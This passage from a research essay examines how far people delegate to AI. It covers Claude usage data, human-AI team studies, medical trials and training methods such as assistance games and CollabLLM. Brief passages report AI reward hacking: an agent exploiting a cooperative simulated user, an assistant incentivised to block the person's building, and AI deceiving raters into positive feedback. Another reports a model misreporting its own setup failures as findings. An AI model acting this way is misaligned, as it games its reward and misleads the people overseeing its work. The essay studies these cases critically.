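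OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its records are consistent with this, as high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. But the amount of text is a poor measure of how much agents decide, because an agent can choose the research direction in one sentence and then write 50,000 words of code.

At both companies, people appear to do most of the planning while agents do more and more of the execution, so Claude's training alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. However, the two companies train their models in broadly similar ways, which could have produced the same tendency in both. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too fast for a change of staff to explain. Better models, better tools or pressure to use them could explain it, but the index doesn't separate these causes.

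### The same model in two products

Users of one product may delegate more than users of another because of the model's training, the product's design or the kind of people who choose that product. Anthropic's June 2026 Index report has the most useful comparison because it covers the same family of models in two settings.

Anthropic rated how much Claude decided by itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), using a measure it had introduced in January (Anthropic, 2026). Websites, games and presentations, which leave many choices open, scored high. Translations and calculations scored low because the request mostly determines the answer. The rating comes closer to measuring delegated judgment than the automation share does, because translating a document is almost pure automation but leaves Claude little to decide.

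Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. They scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

Part of this gap arises because people ask the two products for different things. Let $s_k$ be the share of conversations that produce output $k$, and $a_k$ the average autonomy rating for that output. A standard way to split the gap between two products is

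$$\text{gap} = \sum_k \bar s_k \,(a_k^{\text{code}} - a_k^{\text{chat}}) + \sum_k \bar a_k\,(s_k^{\text{code}} - s_k^{\text{chat}}),$$

where a bar means the average of the two products. The first sum is the part due to more autonomy on the same outputs, and the second is the part due to a different mix of outputs.

For example, suppose half of chat requests are for scripts, with an autonomy rating of 3, and half are for translations, with a rating of 2. The average is 2.5. Suppose also that in Claude Code, 60% of requests are for scripts, rated 3.2, and 40% are for translations, rated 2.2. The average there is 2.8. Of the 0.3-point gap, 0.2 comes from higher autonomy on both outputs and 0.1 from the larger share of scripts.

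Anthropic's real data split in about the same proportions, with roughly two-thirds of the 0.37 points coming from people delegating the same kinds of output more fully in Claude Code and the rest from the mix of outputs. For example, people made similar requests for blog posts in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

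The products also tend to run different models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If Opus decides more by itself, because of its training or because people trust it more, that alone could produce a gap. Anthropic therefore compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper line, and Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product likely matters more than the model.

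That conclusion is reasonable for the difference between these products. The gap persists when both products use Sonnet, so differences in model training can't be the main cause. *AM-Bench* supports the view that a scaffold can have this sort of effect, since some models asked far more often on one scaffold than on the others, and no users chose the scaffold.

The 0.26-point gap among Sonnet conversations probably still partly reflects what people ask for, because Anthropic adjusted for the mix of outputs separately. If that mix explains a third of this gap too, about 0.17 points remain. Sonnet is also a series of models, so if Claude Code users switched to new versions sooner, a small difference in training could also contribute to the gap.

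Training could still have a large influence on delegation, because subtracting one product's score from the other's cancels any effect the two share. If training had made Sonnet a full point more autonomous everywhere, both products would score a point higher and the gap between them would still be 0.26. Critics of AI training mostly worry about this kind of effect, which changes every product at once.

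Training and product design can also act together. The environments for outcome training resemble Claude Code much more than a chat window. A model could learn there to finish jobs without asking, and then do so mainly when it has similar tools. The same model would then act more independently in Claude Code than in chat, and training would explain part of the 0.26 points.

Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same requests and simulated users in two settings, one with coding tools and instructions and the other a plain chat. They would run the test on copies of the model from before and after outcome training. If the difference between the settings grew during training, the product would be bringing out a habit that training had created.

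### People who already wanted to delegate

The comparison also doesn't show whether the product changes people's behavior or attracts people who behave differently. Suppose some users always work at an autonomy level of 3.5 and the rest always work at 2.5, whichever product they use. If the first group accounts for 60% of Claude Code sessions and 34% of chat conversations, Claude Code's average will be 0.26 points higher even though the product changed nobody's behavior.

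The blog posts could have a similar explanation. Someone who opens a coding tool to write a post may have a folder of notes, a saved style guide and a routine that has worked many times. Her single prompt may reflect more of her decisions than another person's 13 rounds in chat. Or she may be filling a website with text she doesn't much care about. Both cases would look like heavy delegation, and Claude Code's design may not have caused either.

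Anthropic's survey shows that different people choose different products. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of their sessions. With occupation held constant, women's use of Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and users who answer surveys may be unusual, but the pattern is consistent with selection.

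People with a higher automation share also thought AI could do more of their work and were more optimistic about its effect on their pay and job security. They may have learned what AI can do by delegating to it, or delegated because they already believed in it. Anthropic found that the link with optimism hardly changed when it controlled for how long people had used Claude.ai, which makes early enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

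Users also want more than one thing from AI. Asked what an economy shaped by AI should look like in ten years, over half of the survey's respondents described some form of meaningful work alongside AI. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many must have wanted both, and someone who did could reasonably delegate a report's formatting to Claude and argue with Claude over its conclusions.

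Differences between countries also suggest that users influence how much they delegate. In earlier work, Anthropic found that people in lower-income countries used Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for their tasks. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries and found that Claude explained and taught at about the same rate in all of them. But users in countries that rank higher on a government AI readiness index more often tried to understand the answers (a correlation of 0.54) and less often just used them (−0.46). If Claude behaves much the same everywhere, its training can't explain why people in different countries use its output differently. With only 19 countries, though, many other national differences could explain those correlations.

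In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated with it more and handed it whole tasks less often than newer users did. One might expect the opposite if Claude were gradually training its users to depend on it. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that sophisticated users might automate more, and it acknowledges that this result counts against the idea. It also warns that people who were unhappy with Claude had probably left by then, and that early users may have differed from later ones from the start.

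Comparing the same person's use of both products would control for stable differences between people. Anthropic could attempt this, since its survey already links sessions from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code to individual respondents. But a person may open Claude Code when she wants to hand something over and the chat when she wants to think, so the comparison could still reflect her reasons for choosing each product. To remove that choice, a company would have to randomly assign people to a product for the same task.

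Changes over time can also help separate the effect of training from other causes, because a new model brings new training to many users at once, while their habits usually change slowly. In the Claude Code data from late 2025, the longest runs grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements contributed. This evidence is fairly weak, because a better model may also finish the same job faster, which would hide a jump in how much people delegate.

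The reverse happened in August 2026, when auto mode became Claude Code's default and the product changed while the users stayed largely the same. If the models also stayed the same in the weeks around the switch, Anthropic could use its records to measure how much a default setting alone changes how many questions Claude asks and how many planning decisions people make.

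## When a human in the loop improves the result

If an AI does a job better alone than with a person's help, handing over the whole job may be sensible. People would then delegate more as models improved, even if nothing in the training encouraged it, and a model that kept consulting them would make the work worse. This is probably the most serious objection to the critics. Experiments can test part of this objection by comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

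### Two standards for a team

A person working with an AI can do better than the person would alone, or better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result *human augmentation* and the second *human-AI synergy*. They use "augmentation" to mean an improvement in the result, but the word can also describe a way of working, which may not improve the result.

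Let $H$, $A$ and $T$ be the average scores of the person, the AI and the team, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores. The two standards are then roughly

$$g_{\text{person}} = \frac{T-H}{s}, \qquad g_{\text{best}} = \frac{T-\max(H,A)}{s}.$$

If $g_{\text{person}}$ is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 69% of unassisted people. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis only needs to know whether the AI helps its doctors. A company that can use the AI alone should look at $g_{\text{best}}$, because a negative value means it could get a better result from whichever of the person and the AI does better alone.

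Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People alone got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone.

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation fits this, assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently and that the team is right whenever both are. On the reviews, exactly one of them would be right 48% of the time. The team's score implies that people picked the right one in 60% of those cases, compared with 69% if they had always sided with the AI. On the birds, exactly one would be right 36% of the time.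 The team's score implies that people picked the right one in 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always sided with themselves.

### Deciding and creating

The 2024 review pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

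The kind of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better performer. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above it. That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs an idea from a person and a lot of routine filling-in that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

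The manager's hiring plan is a creation task under this classification because she wants a document. But the most important part of the plan is deciding on priorities, so the favorable average for creation tasks may not apply to her.

Most of the AI in that review wasn't generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers under a preregistered plan. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the experiments with the most unusual results reduces that gap to 0.20.

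Teams did better on both standards in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This division of work was not randomly assigned across the experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI explained its answers, although the 2024 review had found that explanations made no significant difference.

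The shortfall of 0.35 is less solid than the gain of 0.53. It comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, and researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone on tasks they expect it to do well. A company also has to choose between the person and the AI before it knows which will do better, while the reviews use whichever did better in the experiment. But both reviews include only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models are probably older than those people use now. Newer models are stronger alone, and the 2024 pattern suggests this makes it harder for a person to add anything.

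Even if training models to work alone weakens human-AI teams, preference training and outcome training can't be the whole reason that people and AI combine badly. Teams using the older systems in the 2024 review showed a similar shortfall, and most of those systems had gone through neither kind of training. People's difficulty in judging when advice is wrong is a simpler explanation for much of the shortfall, and human raters in the fact-checking and safety experiments had the same difficulty.

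### Whose turn it is

A good assistant would act alone when it has the advantage and turn to the person when they do. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in a small maze. A person and a model each controlled a figure, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn. The model chose whether to move its own figure or let the person move, with or without a recommended direction. The researchers placed the person's figure two steps closer to the exit than the model's, two steps further away, or at the same distance.

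Three of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved nearly every maze alone. These models gave the person the first move in about 80% of games when the person was closer and in 5% or fewer otherwise. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It gave the person the first move in 43% of games when the person was closer and in 55% when the distances were equal.

Command R involved the person in 42.5% of first moves and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.5%, averaged over the three starting positions. Judged only by how often it turned to the person, Command R would seem the better collaborator. Counts of clarifying questions can mislead in the same way, as can the rising automation of a task that AI has become good at.

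The study is small. Four of the researchers played the human part in all 480 games, and a comparison of four models can't establish that greater ability makes a model more selective. The roles were also nearly the reverse of what the manager wants, because the person mostly contributed a better position and the model did the planning. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure. Whenever a model gave up the first move, it recommended a direction, although the person could ignore the recommendation.

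*AM-Bench* also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which requested missing information in fewer than one in five runs on every scaffold. Perhaps the model recognizes a person's advantage when it can infer it from a map, but overlooks it when it depends on something only the person knows. The two tests differ in too many ways to settle this.

### Doctors, with AI and against it

Medical studies often report only two of the three scores. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI models propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main figures. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with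 textbooks and web search. On emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians worked without the AI, so the study compares people against AI but doesn't test them working together. Microsoft presents MAI-DxO as a tool that helps medical staff, but these scores can't show how well staff would do with it. They might reach 90%, as people did with the birds, or lower the result to below 83%, as people did with the reviews.

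The physicians also had an unusually hard job. 박 reports that the news site TechCrunch objected that they were generalists and internists, while in a hospital specialists or whole teams handle such cases. In an earlier version of the study, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 generalists had no access to colleagues, textbooks or search engines and diagnosed about 20% of the cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

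In a Swedish trial reported in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. Because radiologists read the scans in both groups, the trial did not test AI alone. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

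In this trial, radiologists with AI clearly outperformed radiologists without it in real screening. But no group had the AI read scans alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results. For most women, the AI also replaced one of the two radiologists, leaving the decision with the other. Researchers studying AI use might classify this as automation if they counted readings, or as augmentation if they counted decisions.

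| Comparison | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Very difficult diagnoses, with reference materials | 36% | 83% | Not tested |
| Cancers found by screening | 73.8% | Not tested | 80.5% |

A team of people and AI can sometimes diagnose more accurately than the AI alone, even when the AI is strong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. Pooling avoids the problem in the hotel experiment, since nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI after seeing its answer. But it requires several doctors to diagnose the same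 patient.

### Work that employees would send back

The case for leaving people out is weaker for open-ended work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the first round, the best two models met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

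The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a competent colleague would have suspected the setup. Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model reviewing the result might also have missed the mistake.

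These results have a selection effect because Epoch left out a task that AI already did well. It removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are ones AI had not yet mastered, and the list will shrink as models improve. Epoch also didn't test employees working with the models. A draft that meets 82% of the criteria could save a designer hours or take longer to fix than starting over, depending on how hard it is to find the 18% it misses.

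### What people can do afterwards

All of these experiments score the work itself. A person who gets a better result with AI today may be less able to do or check the work next year. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the averages in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish the effects on learning or skill.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, and the other group scored 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

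How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it for explanations or only asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write or fix most of the code averaged below 40%. But participants chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious or capable programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment that assigned different kinds of help at random to nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some used a tutor version that gave hints without revealing answers, and others had no AI. The chat version raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the chat group scored 17% lower than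 the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students. Both versions used the same model, and the difference in results came from the tutor version's teacher-provided hints and instructions to withhold answers. A company could therefore avoid much of this harm without changing the model's training.

Losing a skill may be a different process from failing to learn one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

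If skill does fade, today's results overstate how well the team will do over time. Suppose the bird experts' own accuracy fell from 81% to 70% because they relied on the AI, but they remained just as good at choosing between its answer and theirs. On the same assumptions as before, the team's accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%. The experts would probably also get worse at choosing, which would lower the team's accuracy further. However, the programming experiment covered a single session, and none of these studies followed people for years or tested whether a little practice without AI would prevent the loss.

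### Reasons that don't depend on the result

Even when an AI does better alone, a person may have good reason to stay involved, such as wanting to learn. A trainee lawyer might draft a contract herself, even though a model could draft it better, because she will later have to judge other people's contracts. That reason doesn't apply to someone who needs one working script and never plans to program again, and he would find unwanted lessons from a model a nuisance.

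Accountability is another reason to keep a human in the loop. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful standard is whether the AI helps the person, even if the AI alone would score higher. But a person responsible for a decision needs the time and skill to change it.

People may also just want to decide for themselves. A couple choosing where to live could reasonably prefer their own choice to one that a model predicts they would enjoy slightly more. This reason still applies as models improve, but it doesn't cover decisions that few people want to make, such as how a spreadsheet rounds its totals.

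The manager's case differs from all three because, until she has chosen her priorities, there is no measure on which the AI could outperform her. The averages in both reviews depend on a measure the researchers fixed before the comparison, such as identifying the right bird or making the right diagnosis. Once she has chosen, the experiments become relevant and may well support letting the model work out the salaries and start dates without her.

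## Training for the result of the conversation or the team

People and AI often work badly together, and one possible remedy is to train the AI on the results they achieve jointly. The reward would then depend on how good the manager's hiring plan is at the end, rather than on the AI's first reply to her, perhaps minus something for the time she spent on the plan.

### A goal only the person knows

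*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea a mathematical form that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same situation $s$ and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what the person does.

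In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, but if she makes them, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but if the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She then loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

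The person teaches and the robot learns because both improve the result they share, even though neither is rewarded separately. Asking questions can improve the result too, and the earlier calculation of when to question the manager was in effect a small assistance game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the framework to conversational agents. Users of these agents can set how much they mind reading questions, writing answers or getting the wrong kind of help.

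Asking permission can pay off too. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with zero for doing nothing. If she approves exactly the actions that are good for her, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting for her decision, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her.

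Suppose an agent wants to post a job advertisement on the manager's behalf. With invented numbers, it thinks there is an 80% chance that the advertisement is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth -20, because she may be about to close that team. Posting it without asking is worth $8 - 4 = 4$ on average. Asking first is worth 8, since she would stop the advertisement if she were closing the team. If the agent were 99% sure that the advertisement was good, asking would be worth 9.9 and posting 9.7, so asking would be a mistake if it distracted her even slightly.

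Assistance games, like the rewards for clarifying questions, assume that the person has a goal from the start, but a manager who hasn't yet decided between her two products has no goal $\theta$ to reveal.

### A test in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan while unsure of both the goal and the person's next move. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct change to a block, by either player, adds a point to the shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

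The first assistant, trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search ahead, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%.

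Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody removed a block from a wall that was too high, it could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

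To try to improve PPO's results, the researchers also rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This barely helped, and they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. This is a specific example of the incentive to replace people that critics fear. A shared reward doesn't create that incentive, because the assistant receives the same reward whoever places the block.

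The study was small, and participants received their blueprints from the researchers, so they had no priorities to set. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full preference training, which they considered hard to apply to Minecraft. They left language models for later but outlined a setup in which one language model would play a user with a hidden task and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task.

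### Scoring a reply by what follows

CollabLLM works much like that recipe. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score each reply with a *multiturn-aware reward*, which is the average score of the conversations that could follow from it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far} + \text{future turns} \mid g)\big].$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply and $g$ is the user's goal. The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

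$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

The task score measures how good the finished work is, for example whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. The third term is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging the conversation is.

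To estimate the reward without human raters, the researchers have the model propose a reply. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user who knows the goal, then continues the conversation with the model for a few turns, and the program scores the outcome. High-scoring replies become examples to imitate, and pairs of better and worse replies become training data for DPO. In a later stage, the model takes part in new simulations as it learns.

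In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. CollabLLM first replies with questions about which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model used as a judge rated the code as more helpful. A reward for correct code gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the questions contained no code. Only the reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation scored the questions clearly higher.

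Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on three tasks with simulated users: recreating online articles, solving coding problems and solving difficult mathematics problems. Their comparison included the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
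| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, articles (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, coding | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The researchers report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the prompted model, or two to four points on each task. Interactivity improved far more, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it, and training had directly rewarded a model's rating of much the same quality. A high score therefore shows that the training had its intended effect, but not that anyone was better off.

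Another comparison on the article task gives better evidence that looking ahead helps. Versions trained on rewards for the immediate reply did worse than versions trained on simulated future turns, even when the immediate reward included efficiency and interactivity. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

After training only on coding, the model also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about a passage of text. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

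Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which some participants found repetitive. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is what a manager with unsettled priorities might need. Another complained about being asked for information they had already given.

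This study had no assistant trained on single replies, so it can't separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of additional training. Only the tests with simulated users included that comparison.

### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users may be the weakest part of the method. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that language models trained to be good assistants play users who are too cooperative and well organized. Real users leave things out, change their minds and phrase requests badly.

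Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on whole conversations, changing only the simulated user. Some simulated users were ordinary models playing a role, and one was fine-tuned on messages real people sent to ChatGPT models. The researchers compared the resulting assistants on 1,024 real conversations, with language models as judges, and in a writing study with 283 people.

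| Simulated user during training | Preferred to the original by model judges | Preferred to the original by people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a role | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model playing a role, with varied personalities | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest role-playing user produced no detectable gain for real people. The assistant had mostly learned to suit its simulator. Its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 in conversations with the role-playing user it had trained with, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the more realistic simulator. Using a larger model to play the role didn't help significantly, but fine-tuning a larger model on real messages did. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where the result depends less on understanding what the user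 wants.

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing user, but its participants did prefer it, so the two studies partly conflict. They used different models, rewards and evaluations. Participants in the newer study chose between two replies at every turn, a comparison that can undervalue a question, while CollabLLM's participants used a single assistant and rated the whole experience. Suh and colleagues make a strong case that realistic simulators matter, but their method could miss some of the benefit of good questions.

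A cooperative simulated user can also teach an agent to cheat. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues found that their agent kept asking whether the user wanted to provide more information. The simulated user responded each time by revealing the next part of its goal, so the agent earned high rewards without working out what information it needed. They therefore switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

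Developers could use real people's satisfaction as the reward instead, but a model can game that too. Laidlaw and colleagues cite research in which people gave positive feedback to unhelpful actions because the AI had fooled them. Satisfaction may be a poor reward even without deception, since users gave above-average thumbs-up ratings to conversations in which Claude might have been taking over their decisions. In theory, an assistance game avoids this because the reward depends on what the person wants, whatever rating they give, but the developer still needs a judge that knows the person's goal. Tests hidden from the user can serve as that judge for code, but not for the manager's priorities.

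### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Some AI systems only recommend a decision, without any conversation, and a person accepts or overrides it. The team's result then depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an insurer has to decide 100 claims, with invented numbers. Model A is right on 90 of them and gives no sign of which are doubtful. Model B is right on 87. It flags 30 claims as doubtful and is right on 59% of those, but on the other 70 it is right 99% of the time. A solo evaluation would favor A. Now add an employee who is 80% accurate on the claims B flags. If she accepts B's advice on the rest, the team gets

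$$70 \times 0.99 + 30 \times 0.80 = 93.3$$

claims right. With A, she doesn't know which ten recommendations are wrong. If she is about 80% accurate on the other claims too, she can do no better than to accept everything and get 90 right.

B is better only if she judges more than 69% of the flagged claims correctly. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, B also loses its advantage once the time she spends on each flagged claim is worth more than 22% of the value of a right decision.

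Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to train models for this kind of teamwork. In their setup, a correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs $\beta$, and a person who decides a case herself pays $\lambda$ in effort and is right with probability $a$. She should accept the AI's advice when its stated confidence is at least

$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

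If she is always right, her effort subtracts 0.5 from the team's score and a mistake subtracts 1, the threshold is 75%. Ordinary training rewards better predictions everywhere. The *team loss* that Bansal and colleagues used is constant below the threshold, because she will decide those cases herself. Training can therefore give up accuracy there to make the model more reliable on the cases she will accept.

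The researchers trained two kinds of model on six datasets, including records of loans, criminal reoffending and hospital deaths. The human-AI team's expected score, which uses the model's stated probabilities, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the score based on whether decisions were right or wrong fell in 9 of the 12, including all eight with real data. On one set of credit records, the model learned to give uncertain predictions for every case, which left every decision to the person. Judged by actual decisions, the team would have done better with the ordinary model.

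The people in these experiments were also simulated, and in the main comparison they never made mistakes. The insurance example shows that the most accurate model isn't always the best teammate, but this training method didn't reliably produce a better one.

### Agreeing with people to earn their trust

Bansal and colleagues assumed that people rely on an AI according to its stated confidence. People also seem to lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this with a decision-maker who follows her own judgment when she is confident. When she is unsure, the probability that she follows the AI equals the share of her confident cases on which it agrees with her.

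Suppose she is right on half of the cases she is unsure about, and the AI is right on 80% of them. If the AI agrees with her on 90% of the cases she is sure about, she follows it on 90% of the uncertain ones and gets $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 77\%$ of them right. If it agrees with her on only 60%, she follows it 60% of the time and gets 68% right, even if the AI was correct every time it disagreed with her. To bring her back to 77% despite the lost trust, the AI would need to be right on 95% of the uncertain cases.

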